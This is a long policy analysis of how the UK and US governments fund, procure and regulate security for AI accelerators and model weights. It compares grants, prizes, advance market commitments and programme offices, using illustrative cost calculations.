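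The deal is also in court. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that documents from the case show Intel gave up the stake for money it had already been awarded, and that a judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. If companies come to expect new conditions after winning an award, they may hesitate to start a plant or research project that depends on one.

A related Pentagon project gives better evidence that AI chip designers might use Intel's plants. RAMP-C, which began in 2021, aimed to make advanced chips securely in a commercial factory instead of a closed military one. According to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026), the project paid NVIDIA and others to make test chips with Intel's advanced 18A process, and Intel completed the project in July 2026. A test chip lets a designer try a process without committing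 to it, so the project doesn't show that NVIDIA will make accelerators at Intel's plants. It also doesn't show that inspectors could find a Trojan in an accelerator made there.

### CHIPS Act research money

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion for factories and $13 billion for research and training. It reserves no fixed share for hardware security, so the amount spent on security depends on which projects officials choose.

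One large recent award has nothing for chip security among its stated aims. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* set out a $500 million award for using AI to discover new materials. It covers four areas:

- replacements for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in chip factories
- catalysts for making chemicals and cleaning exhaust gases
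- magnets without rare-earth metals
- batteries for factories' backup power

These projects could make chip production less dependent on foreign suppliers. Chipmaking equipment needs neodymium magnets, for example, and China makes more than 90% of the world's supply. But a factory that uses American magnets and batteries could still make a chip with a hidden circuit.

The award is five times Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for a working version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It addresses a real risk, since an interruption in the supply of materials could stop a factory completely. But the award also shows that a government can spend heavily on "supply-chain risk" without funding any research on tampering.

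The Commerce Department received a minority stake in SandboxAQ as part of the deal. The department's research office was still inviting proposals for research, prototypes and commercial products that advance microelectronics. A project on tamper-responsive packaging might qualify, but it would have to compete with projects that make chips faster or cheaper.

### How an advance market commitment works

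With an advance market commitment (AMC), a government promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist if it meets a set specification. The promise gives companies a reason to pay for the research themselves.

Suppose a company would have to spend £30 million to develop a secure accelerator module, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it will earn a margin of £3,000 on each module, meaning the difference between the price and the cost of making it. The project breaks even if

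chance of success × margin per unit × units sold = development cost

With these figures, the government would need to promise to buy 20,000 modules, since 0.5 × £3,000 × 20,000 = £30 million. If the company succeeded, it would earn £60 million and keep £30 million after development costs. If it failed, it would lose £30 million.

The required promise changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Situation | Modules the government must promise to buy |
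|---|---|
| Even chance of success, as above | 20,000 |
| One in four chance of success | 40,000 |
| Even chance, and the company expects to sell 5,000 modules to other customers | 15,000 |
| Even chance, but the company waits four years for its earnings and wants a 10% annual return | About 29,300 |

If each module cost £10,000, the government would pay £200 million for 20,000 of them, or nothing if the project failed. That is a good arrangement if the government needs 20,000 modules. If it needs only 2,000, a grant or a prototype contract would be cheaper, unless other governments or cloud companies also promised to buy modules.

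Companies also have to believe that the government will keep its word. A signed contract with money set aside is more convincing than a policy that a new minister could cancel. The withdrawn American export rules described earlier show how quickly expected demand for secure hardware can disappear.

As with a prize, security is harder to specify than speed. A list of attacks will leave others out, but if the specification requires only that the module resist a capable state, a company can't know in advance whether the government will pay. As a compromise, the government could pay most of the price once the module passes a fixed set of tests, and the rest if independent specialists fail to break it after trying for a year. The company would need a higher margin to accept the extra risk.

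A specification can also become obsolete. If development takes four years, an accelerator that was in demand at the start may be too slow for leading AI work by the end. The government could avoid this by specifying the protection and letting companies choose the chip, provided it meets a minimum speed set relative to products on sale at delivery.

### Britain's order for AI chips

Britain's commitment is for inference chips, which run trained AI models. The government first offered £100 million, later raised this to £150 million, and planned to award the contracts in summer 2026. In December it announced that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai would share contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

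The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer for researchers. *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), describes a system with general-purpose AI hardware from an established supplier and separate modules for the newer inference chips, so researchers could keep working if one of the new designs performed badly.

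The announcement presents the purchase as a way to create jobs, help British companies grow and reduce AI's energy use. There is no clear public sign that the specification requires tamper protection, encrypted memory or attestation. The UK government's hardware plan had said that public buyers could set expectations for security as well as performance, so requiring these protections would have been consistent with its policy. Fractile's founder expects the AI Security Institute to be among the users. If the institute tests confidential models on these machines, weak protection could expose the models' weights.

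It is also hard to know how much private research the promise caused. The three contracts average about £49 million. At a 30% margin, each company would have about £15 million to put towards development, which is useful but much less than the £165 million Fractile raised in May 2026. The government's investment fund has also invested in Fractile and OLIX. For these companies, a working installation that other customers can visit may be worth more than the profit on the order.

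The plan includes a further £250 million purchase of specialised chips, which gives the government another chance to ask for security. It could require every bidder to provide attestation and encrypted weights, then give extra credit for protection against physical attack. Requiring complete tamper resistance might leave it with no bidders, because nobody yet sells an accelerator that meets RAND's highest level.

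For now, the plan's dedicated security money is in the separate £18 million research programme. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced that part of this money would pay for a Secure Hardware Lab run by lowRISC, the non-profit that made CHERIoT test boards. The lab will help British companies develop technology that better resists cyberattacks. It could also help the government write and test a security specification for the next purchase.

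### Pre-commercial procurement in Germany

Pre-commercial procurement is a European method of buying research before a product exists. A public agency hires several companies or research teams to work on the same problem, usually in stages. They begin with designs, and the best go on to build and test prototypes. Unlike under an AMC, the agency pays for the work as it proceeds and does not promise to buy the finished product in quantity.

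Germany's Cyberagentur, a state-owned agency founded in 2020 to fund cybersecurity research, uses this method for its programme on trustworthy IT. The programme aims to make computer systems that can be mathematically proven secure. Unlike a test, a proof can show that a whole class of error is impossible, if its assumptions are true.

Hardware and software need to be studied together because proofs about software depend on assumptions about the processor. Engineers might prove that a program never reveals a secret key, but the program could still leak it if the processor doesn't behave as they assumed. They would also have to prove that the processor's design follows its specification, and the buyer would still need to check that the foundry had made the chip according to that design.

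The method would suit the simple parts of an AI security system, such as a guarantee processor or the restricted accelerator in a secure weight module. An agency could pay three teams to design one, ask independent experts to check their proofs, and pay the best two to build prototypes. The teams usually keep the rights to their inventions and the agency gets a right to use the results, so a team could later sell its design to a cloud company.

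The main disadvantage is that a European agency normally has to hold a new competition to buy the finished product in quantity, whereas an American other transaction can be followed by a direct production order. A new competition keeps prices down and lets in companies that joined late, but a team may finish a good prototype and find no customer. An agency could reduce that risk by recruiting likely buyers to help set the requirements, or by following the research with an AMC.

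### What the 2026 defence act could do

A buyer can also create demand by making security a condition of all its purchases. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and then to change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. Contractors have no new duties under the section until the Pentagon changes those rules, so Eclypsium was premature in describing it as an existing requirement for AI hardware and software.

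The framework must cover both physical security and cybersecurity, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the theft of AI systems or data. The law explicitly includes model weights, source code, training data, and the methods used to build a model among the things to protect.

Congress wanted the strictest rules for the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. Contractors would have to protect these systems at a level similar to national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive computers. Lower-risk systems would face lighter rules. The Pentagon must also weigh the rules' benefits against the harm from slowing AI development, so it could drop an expensive hardware requirement.

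The duties would apply to organisations that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon under a contract or other agreement. That would include a model developer or cloud company working under an "other transaction" agreement. A chipmaker that only sold accelerators to the cloud company would not be directly covered, but the cloud company might demand attestation or better tamper protection from it to comply.

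U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems, covering threats such as altered models, supply-chain attacks and attempts to copy a model through its answers. It also required a review of the Pentagon's current practice, including gaps in protection and any further money or legal powers it needed.

| Requirement | Deadline |
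|---|---|
| AI security policy under section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Progress update to Congress under section 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on current AI security practice under section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Security framework and new procurement rules under section 1513 | None |

All three deadlines have passed. The law requires the Pentagon to send the update and the report to congressional committees but not to publish them, and it is unclear how much of the work the Pentagon has completed. Without a deadline for the procurement rules, a company can't know when its customers will need more secure hardware or how secure that hardware will have to be.

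The framework may also overlap with work under Section 1533 of the same act. That section creates a team to write standards for assessing AI models, including their security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Two sets of requirements would burden small suppliers unless the Pentagon made them consistent.

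Even a clear rule might create too little demand to change the main commercial product. Suppose it costs $40 million to design a tamper-responsive version of an accelerator. If the Pentagon's contractors need 2,000, the design adds $20,000 to the cost of each. If a cloud company buys 200,000 to serve all its customers, the design adds $200 to each. Cloud companies could instead build a small, separate service for the Pentagon and leave their other data centres unchanged. The rule would then protect military copies of a model while the developer's own copies remained on ordinary hardware.

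## Who is paying to stop the theft of model weights?

Britain and the United States both consider model weights worth protecting, but very little of the money they have publicly awarded is clearly meant to prevent their theft. Britain has set up a research programme on the problem without announcing a budget, and its most relevant public award so far is a university grant of at most £200,000. The most detailed American plan, Nevo's national sprint to SL5, is still a proposal and would end with data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Some American work is secret, so public sources can't show total spending.

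### Britain's programme on secure AI infrastructure

Three public bodies run the British programme: the technology department DSIT; the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models; and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), they will support research on protecting model weights and other sensitive assets. The government also wants AI companies to see Britain as a safe place to develop and run their best models.

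That document, published on 29 January, was a call for information. Companies, universities and other experts had 30 days to send up to five pages about threats and the technology that might help. The government asked how mature each idea was, how much it would slow a system down, and whether operators could add it to existing machines. It also asked who would buy better protection and how much investment the threat justified. Those were useful questions to ask early, given SHIELD's struggle to find a customer. But replies had to leave out sensitive security details, so companies couldn't describe their worst weaknesses.

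The call offered no money. The government said it was "not a procurement or funding competition".

It listed eight possible areas of research. The four closest to the hardware are cross-domain solutions, trusted computing, confidential computing, and monitoring links between chips. The other four are controls on copying weights, advanced cryptography, better records of what an AI system is doing, and defences against attackers who learn about a model from its answers.

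A cross-domain solution is a gateway between networks with different levels of trust, such as a secret military network and the internet. The simplest kind, a data diode, uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An AI service must both receive questions and send answers, so its gateway would have to inspect outgoing data and limit its volume.

Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and an average answer is two kilobytes of text. A small government service could limit its output to one gigabyte a day, enough for 500,000 answers. A thief who used that entire limit to smuggle out the weights would need 2,000 days, or more than five years. A popular service that sends 100 million answers a day would need a limit of at least 200 gigabytes, which would let the thief finish in ten days. A thief who used only 1% of that larger limit to avoid attention would still finish in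 less than three years. The operator of a popular service could put a separate gateway around each copy of the model, but would then have many gateways to defend.

Trusted computing helps a machine run only approved software. In secure boot, for example, each program checks a digital signature on the next one before starting it. The government is interested in extending attestation beyond hardware and firmware to the weights and the parts of an AI agent. This is harder across a cluster than on one server. An operator with 10,000 machines may update them in batches, so several versions are legitimate at once, and a checker that wrongly rejects a legitimate version could interrupt a job running on all the machines.

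The government wants confidential computing to be more resistant to side-channel attacks, and it wants stronger evidence that the protection works. Without that evidence, a developer renting machines in someone else's data centre has to trust the chipmaker's claims about its own product.

Monitoring the links between accelerators, servers and storage could catch an intruder who is already inside the cluster. Weights cross these links constantly during normal work, so their movement alone isn't suspicious. The monitor would have to detect an unusual destination or pattern without slowing the chips.

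The UK government planned to use the replies to the call to choose research priorities and design pilots, including tests of different approaches in a controlled environment. By 20 May, it had not updated the call's public page, and by December there was still no clear public sign of a pilot or a budget.

Ministers have announced a good deal of other money for "AI security", a phrase that usually means protecting people from AI or using AI to defend other computers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four such investments, worth £415 million in total:

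- £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats
- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents

The Treasury describes AISI's £120 million as money for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. AISI might use some of it for the infrastructure programme, but the description doesn't mention model weights. Earlier in October, the AI minister suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to build expertise in AI verification (checking that AI systems follow rules). Verification could use some of the same attestation hardware as weight security, but *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports no budget for verification.

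### AISI's grants and the LASR call

The UK AI Security Institute's own grants mostly support research on how AI behaves and how it affects society. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications, on subjects ranging from disinformation to the use of AI in courts. The award closest to weight security went to C3Infer, an Imperial College London project on running AI models confidentially and in separate compartments. Confidential computing can protect weights as well as users' questions. At the salary assumed earlier, £200,000 would pay one researcher for about a year, which might be enough to build software for existing chips but not to design a new one.

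AISI later opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) set the grants at £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The fund covers safe and secure AI in general, so a project on protecting weights would have to compete with work on many other risks.

A much larger AISI scheme, the Alignment Project, has over £27 million, including money from OpenAI and Microsoft, for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Alignment research aims to make AI act as people intend, which doesn't stop anyone from copying a model.

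The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a British partnership between government, universities and industry, has funded work on the AI supply chain. LASR's *AI Supply Chain Security* invited British companies to join an eight-week programme from February to April 2026, sponsored by the American network company Cisco. Companies would receive funding, technical advice and a system for testing their ideas, but LASR didn't say how much money was available.

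LASR suggested signing model weights cryptographically, so that a machine could check them before running them. Car makers already do something similar with the software in a vehicle's control units. A signature would reveal whether someone had altered or replaced the weights, but it wouldn't prevent theft, because a thief can still copy a signed file. LASR also asked for ways to protect AI on sensors, drones and industrial equipment, where an attacker may be able to pick up the device and extract the model. An enclosure designed for one of those low-power devices might not suit a hot data-centre accelerator, and eight weeks is too short to make a new chip.

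### ARIA's two programmes

ARIA, which commissioned the early work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, has two larger programmes that touch on the problem. *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes £49.8 million of ARIA funding, mainly for tools that let AI agents deal with each other securely. One part of the programme concerns evidence about the physical world, such as proof that a sensor reading is genuine. ARIA planned to spend about £2 million to £3 million on a research centre for this subject, and perhaps to fund some smaller projects of £100,000 to £300,000.

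The centre could study tamper-resistant hardware and the chip fingerprints described earlier. Both are relevant to AI accelerators, but ARIA's example is a tamper-resistant sensor. ARIA normally requires teams to release their software under open licences, which would help with attestation tools because outsiders need to inspect them. It will consider requests to keep some results private.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity work, addresses theft more directly. One of its target areas is the software and systems that run AI models, and it lists the theft or alteration of weights among the dangers. ARIA argues that AI is making software flaws much easier to find, and that defenders should respond by proving mathematically that important programs can't misbehave in specified ways.

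Such proofs used to be expensive. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code. At $250,000 a person-year, that is about $730 per line. ARIA expects AI to cut the cost by writing the proofs, which a much simpler program can then check. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. Newer models should do better, but someone still has to decide what the program should guarantee.

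ARIA planned to pay three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one week to study the results and pick the next target. The attackers can watch the work throughout the cycle and have their own contract of £2 million to £3 million. This suits security research because builders learn about mistakes within weeks. The schedule wouldn't work for a physical enclosure if each new version took months to make.

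One of ARIA's suggested projects is a gateway that forces every output from an AI system through a series of checks. A proof could show that no output bypasses the checks, but it wouldn't show that the checks recognise stolen weights. ARIA leaves supply-chain attacks, physical side channels, and bribery and other manipulation of staff out of the programme because it says they need separate defences. A successful team could therefore close several of the routes in RAND's catalogue but leave the hardware routes open.

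### How much of the British money is relevant?

| Programme | Total | Part closest to hardware or weight security | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI infrastructure | No announced budget | The whole programme | Call for information closed in February 2026 |
| AISI systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | One grant of up to £200,000 | Awarded |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | No stated share | Applications closed in August 2025 |
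| LASR supply-chain call | Not stated | Signing weights and protecting AI on small devices | Due to finish in April 2026 |
| Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | One centre, about £2 million to £3 million | First awards due by June 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI cybersecurity call | £20 million | No fixed share, but £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team | First projects due to start in September 2026 |
| Hardware Security R&D Programme | £18 million | Memory security and a Secure Hardware Lab | Lab announced in December 2026 |

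If one Safeguarded AI team chose to protect model weights, the identifiable amounts in the table would total about £5 million to £7 million, excluding the hardware security programme. That £18 million programme could more than triple the total. However, the Secure Hardware Lab that the Cabinet Office announced may help protect the servers around an accelerator but not the accelerator itself.

These totals are planned budgets and ceilings, not actual spending. Adding them together also hides a gap between the projects, since nobody on the list has clearly received money to build a tamper-responsive enclosure for a data-centre accelerator.

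### Nevo's sprint to SL5

In 2025 Nevo proposed a much larger effort for the United States. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate it for two to three years. Several agencies would work in parallel on hardware, software, staff and buildings.

| Agency | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Make existing AI software safer, develop proofs for it, and fund secure hardware together with the National Science Foundation |
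| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Develop background checks for AI staff and stricter controls on access to weights |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Help with access controls and study the feasibility of an SL5 data centre |
| Commerce Department | Map the supply chains for AI hardware and software |
| NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Attack important AI systems every three months to find weaknesses |
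| Defence or Energy Department | Build secure data centres, starting with small pilots |

CISA or CAISI would also run sites for testing AI hardware against physical attack. Nevo thinks each task would be worthwhile on its own, so an agency could begin without waiting for the White House to organise everything.

The data centres would come in three steps. CAISI and the Defence and Energy departments would first find out whether they could convert existing buildings, what a new one would need, and who would have the legal power to run it. One of the two departments would then set up small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Staff could practise there, engineers could test individual parts of an SL5 system, and government users could run sensitive work.

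The pilots could also shelter a model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous or important. But if its developer had trained it in an ordinary data centre, a spy might already have a copy. Moving the model would protect it only from later thefts, and only if the developer deleted or secured every other copy.

Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it. US security clearances normally require citizenship, which could be awkward for AI companies because many of their researchers are not American citizens. Nevo suggests that Congress may have to change employment law to allow stricter checks, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

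### Is it worth building before anyone needs it?

Nevo's main argument for starting now is that reaching SL5 would take years, while a model could become strategically important much sooner. He wants the government to develop the tools in advance and decide later whether to use them. A ready secure design doesn't slow down a company that chooses not to install it.

The value of this option depends on how likely the government is to need it. If it pays for protection in advance, it breaks even when

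chance of needing it × harm avoided by having it ready = cost

With a one in five chance of needing it, the harm avoided would have to be at least five times the cost.

| What the government pays for in advance | Illustrative cost | Harm it would have to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Research and a feasibility study | $200 million | $1 billion |
| A full-scale data centre that would otherwise not exist | $30 billion | $150 billion |
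| Only the extra security, for a data centre the government would build anyway | $6 billion | $30 billion |

Early research is therefore much easier to justify than a complete data centre. Spending on things that last is also easier to justify. A building, a trained staff or an attestation standard could serve several generations of chips, while the accelerators might become too slow for leading AI work within a few years. Even research loses value if nobody maintains it, since attackers will find new methods and the specialists will move to other jobs.

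Nevo gives no breakdown of the tens of billions. The largest commercial AI data centres also cost that much, so a large part of the money would presumably buy ordinary chips, buildings and power. A funder needs to know how much SL5 adds to the cost. The feasibility study could estimate this by pricing two versions of the same site, one with normal commercial security and one with SL5. A pilot would then give real figures for the slower computing, extra guards and longer repairs.

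A single $20 billion construction programme would cost 200 times Petrie and Aarne's highest budget for a working version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The two aren't substitutes, because a sealed accelerator can't replace staff vetting or protect against a bomb. But it would be wasteful to build the site first and then find that no accelerator was fit to install there.

### Sharing secret methods

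Parts of the plan depend on intelligence agencies giving AI companies help they normally withhold. Nevo wants agencies to license their anti-tamper designs to chipmakers, but a foreign agency could then buy an accelerator that used them and take it apart. It would also learn about any weapons that used the same design. The government could avoid this by supplying protected components only to its own secure sites, but then commercial data centres wouldn't benefit.

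The proposed test attacks on AI systems create a similar conflict. Nevo wants the NSA and its partners to use flaws that software makers don't know about, and companies to quickly fix whatever the tests reveal. Suppose the NSA has found such a flaw in the firmware of a common server and is using it to spy on another country. If it used the flaw in a test and explained it to the AI company, the manufacturer would probably release a fix, and the NSA would lose its access. The NSA would therefore have a reason to test with less valuable flaws, so a company might pass the test and still be vulnerable to the methods a rival state keeps for its most important targets.

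Agencies can reduce the problem by sharing conclusions instead of methods. They could tell a chipmaker that an enclosure failed and which part was weak, without explaining the tool that defeated it, but the lack of detail may make the repair slower and more expensive. Cleared engineers at the company could receive the details, and Nevo proposes faster security clearances for this purpose. Those engineers would still have to persuade colleagues to change a design for reasons they couldn't disclose.

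Much of the sprint doesn't need secret technology. Agencies could map suppliers, improve attestation, verify software and run a small pilot with the best commercial equipment. That work wouldn't reach SL5 by itself, but it would show which gaps only the intelligence agencies could fill.

### What the United States has taken up

Some American policies resemble parts of the sprint. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and NIST among those leading the work. It also recommended that agencies help AI developers guard against hackers and insiders. The plan provided no budget. The plan and Nevo's essay both date from 2025, so the overlap doesn't show that officials adopted his ideas.

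| Part of the sprint | Closest public American action | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for an SL5 data centre | The AI Action Plan's call for standards, and a 2026 NIST draft on data-centre security | Policy and technical advice |
| DARPA research on secure AI hardware | BORDEAUX, which covers vulnerabilities in AI hardware | Research awards, with details and total budget undisclosed |
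| Protection against theft and insiders | Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | A future requirement for Pentagon contractors |

None of these amounts to the coordinated programme that Nevo described. AI Forge, DARPA's more open programme, has no research challenge on securing chips or preventing weight theft. On 30 November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. It is a call for action, so it is weak evidence of what agencies may already be doing in secret.

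Congress could assign more of the work through the next defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, covers the Pentagon, the Energy Department's national security work and the intelligence agencies, all of which would have major roles in Nevo's sprint. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, because an authorisation act mainly sets policy and approves spending levels.

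## How should a funder choose between the instruments?

A funder should pay for effort while it can't yet say what a secure device must withstand, and for results once it can test for them. Many AI hardware security projects begin with a vague goal and end with a device that testers can attack, so they may need a different instrument at each stage.

### What the funder already knows

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a funder ask whether it can describe the problem, specify a verifiable solution, and identify the teams best able to produce it.

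A funder that can describe the problem and knows the best teams, but can't specify the solution, should consider a programme office, a joint venture or a research contract, which pay for genuine attempts and let researchers change direction. A funder that can specify the solution but doesn't know who will find it should consider a prize, milestone payments or an advance market commitment (AMC), because capable teams will put themselves forward. A funder should contract to buy the product from a chosen supplier only if it can answer yes to every question above.

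The right instrument can differ within one project. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for shielded racks that meet an existing NSA specification, which a laboratory can check by measuring the signals that escape. It also calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware, and no meter can measure that protection. A funder could buy the racks now but would have to fund research on the accelerators.

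A vague target would discourage companies from competing for a prize, because the government could always claim that the winning design fell short. It would do little harm in a grant, which pays for the work whether or not the design meets the target.

Clancy and colleagues describe a mandate that worked for one technology but not another. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to blend in growing amounts of biofuel. Producers met the targets for corn ethanol, which they already knew how to make. Making ethanol from plant fibre still required scientific advances, and the regulator repeatedly had to cut the required volumes of it. A rule that AI servers bought by the government must support attestation would resemble the corn target, because leading accelerators already have the necessary keys. Requiring accelerators to withstand physical attack by the most capable states would resemble the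 fibre target.

This framework comes from economic theory and a few examples. Clancy and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether governments that follow the framework get better results.

### Combining payments for effort and results

Funders often can't tell promising teams from weak ones, and a prize can help separate them. Suppose Firm A would spend £4 million on an attempt with a 10% chance of success, while Firm B would spend £5 million on one with a 50% chance. Giving each firm a £5 million grant costs the funder £10 million and gives a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. A £10 million prize attracts only Firm B, because Firm A would expect to win just £1 million. The prize costs the funder £5 million on average and gives a 50% chance of success.

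If the funder wanted both firms to try, it would have to raise the prize to £40 million to attract Firm A. Paying that much to each firm that succeeded would cost £24 million on average, more than twice the cost of the grants.

*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026, preliminary draft) reaches a general version of this result. In its model, the cheapest scheme almost always includes some payment for results. But if the funder has to choose between pure grants and pure prizes, grants are cheaper when there are few firms or when the funder needs a high chance of success. Few companies can design an AI accelerator, so the model supports paying most of the cost up front and adding a bonus for passing an attack test. The model assumes that the funder can define success in advance, which funders often can't do for security.

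The model also leaves out the difficulty of raising money. A company that spends £15 million now and waits four years for a prize would need about £23.6 million if its investors want 12% a year. A government that borrows the same £15 million at 4% would owe about £17.5 million after four years. The difference is about £6 million, before allowing for the risk of failure.

A funder can offer a production order as part of the reward. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that the best scheme combines a cash prize with a follow-on contract and relies mainly on the contract. But the inventor may not be the cheapest manufacturer. A small laboratory might design an excellent enclosure but make it badly, so the funder could let it share the order with an established server company.

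### The instruments compared

The table describes typical versions of each instrument. A funder can negotiate many of the terms.

| Instrument | Must success be testable in advance? | Who pays before there is a result? | Can the work stay secret? | Who usually owns the result? | How soon can it help? | Does it need a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Only for each phase | Government | Yes | The team, with some government rights | Three to five years | Not to start, but results may go unused without one |
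| Grant | No | Government | Rarely | The researchers | About a year for a study, longer for a device | No |
| Matched grant | No | Government and company | Partly | The company | Several years | The company's own money suggests that it expects one |
| Prize | Yes | Entrants | Rarely | Entrants, unless the rules differ | About two years for software, longer for chips | No, but likely sales attract entrants |
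| Bug bounty | Yes, for each flaw | Researchers, with their time | Partly, if the sponsor invites them | The sponsor receives the findings | A few months, if a design exists | No, but someone must fix the flaws |
| Prototype other transaction | Only for each milestone | Mostly government | Yes | Negotiable | One to 16 months to award, then the work itself | The Pentagon must have a possible use |
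| Fixed-price purchase | Yes | The company | Yes | The company, with some government rights | Quickly, if the product exists | The government is the buyer |
| Advance market commitment | Yes | The company | Partly | The company | Several years | The government promises to buy |

A strict need for secrecy rules out open prizes even when every other feature favours them. The amount of money teams must risk can also rule them out, since a prize attracts only teams whose expected winnings cover their costs. An advance market commitment (AMC) can be awkward for an American agency because, as Clancy and colleagues note, Congress usually limits how long an agency can hold money before spending it. The agency might need an outside body to hold the fund.

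Programme offices and grants both pay for effort, but they suit different research. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the DARPA model works best for research with a clear mission on early-stage technologies. Programme managers may also take more risks than a review panel. Goldstein and Kearney found that managers at ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's version of DARPA, tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed, with no significant loss of short-term performance. A panel that averages its reviewers' scores would probably reject many of those proposals. An unusual but promising way to cool a sealed chip might therefore do better with a programme manager, while a benchmark for confidential computing could go to an ordinary panel.

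When the government needs protection within a year or two, it may have to buy something other than a new chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that existing technology is good enough to build an SL5 site for running finished models, although RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The site would divide its systems into isolated parts and use one-way data links. It would also have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, so it would suit emergency services and national security better than a popular chatbot. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping first. If RAND is right, new enclosures would be most valuable in ordinary data centres and for training, where operators couldn't accept the site's restrictions.

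Ownership should depend on who will use the result. A chipmaker won't manufacture a design unless it can make money from it, so the funder should usually let the chipmaker keep the rights. A common attestation format should be free for everyone. Some useful work yields no product to own or sell. For example, a team that discovers a new way through a protective mesh helps every later designer, but a prize for the finished enclosure wouldn't reward the team, so the funder should pay it directly.

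If cloud companies will buy the product, public money needs to cover only part of the development cost. If the government will be the main user, Clancy and colleagues favour a procurement contract, because the government can write the requirements to fit its needs.

### An enclosure in three stages

Suppose a British funder wants a tamper-responsive enclosure for AI servers. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that confidential computing was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, so it can't do this job alone. Their technique for recognising individual GPUs might expose a chip that uses another chip's stolen key, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the model weights.

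The funder begins with a £2 million grant for a feasibility study. The team puts sensors and cooling around a heater that gets as hot as an accelerator, and decides what the enclosure should do when someone breaks in. Erasing the keys may be enough to stop a theft. If the enclosure must also destroy the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne suggest using capacitors, which engineers could add to existing servers, to send a damaging voltage into the chip. They also describe a layer of reactive material that would burn the chip, but consider it more experimental.

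Half of such studies succeed. The funder then signs a £15 million agreement for prototypes that work around real accelerators, and half of these projects succeed too. Finally, it pays an independent team £3 million to attack the prototypes, and 60% pass. The funder stops as soon as a stage fails, so:

expected cost = £2m + (0.5 × £15m) + (0.25 × £3m) = £10.25m

chance of success = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%

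Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives about £68 million per successful enclosure. If the funder always spent the full £20 million, each success would cost about £133 million.

An earlier attack test could reduce the cost further. Suppose specialists charged £1 million to attack a rough model after the feasibility study and caught half of the designs that would have failed the final test. The expected cost would fall to £9.1 million, or about £61 million per success, because the funder would pay for fewer prototypes that go on to fail.

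These prices are illustrative, but they can be compared with those of American projects. DoD's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists $4.8 million for GUARD, which combines commercial NVIDIA GPUs with a separate security component and aims to raise the combination from TRL 2 or 3 to TRL 5. A three-year project to develop a secure processor costs $7.8 million. DoD is also spending $990,000 on a survey of advanced chip packages and ways to test their security, and $600,000 on a printable ink that can destroy electronics. GUARD is for compact field equipment, and an enclosure for a hot data-centre accelerator would probably cost more, so £15 million is plausible.

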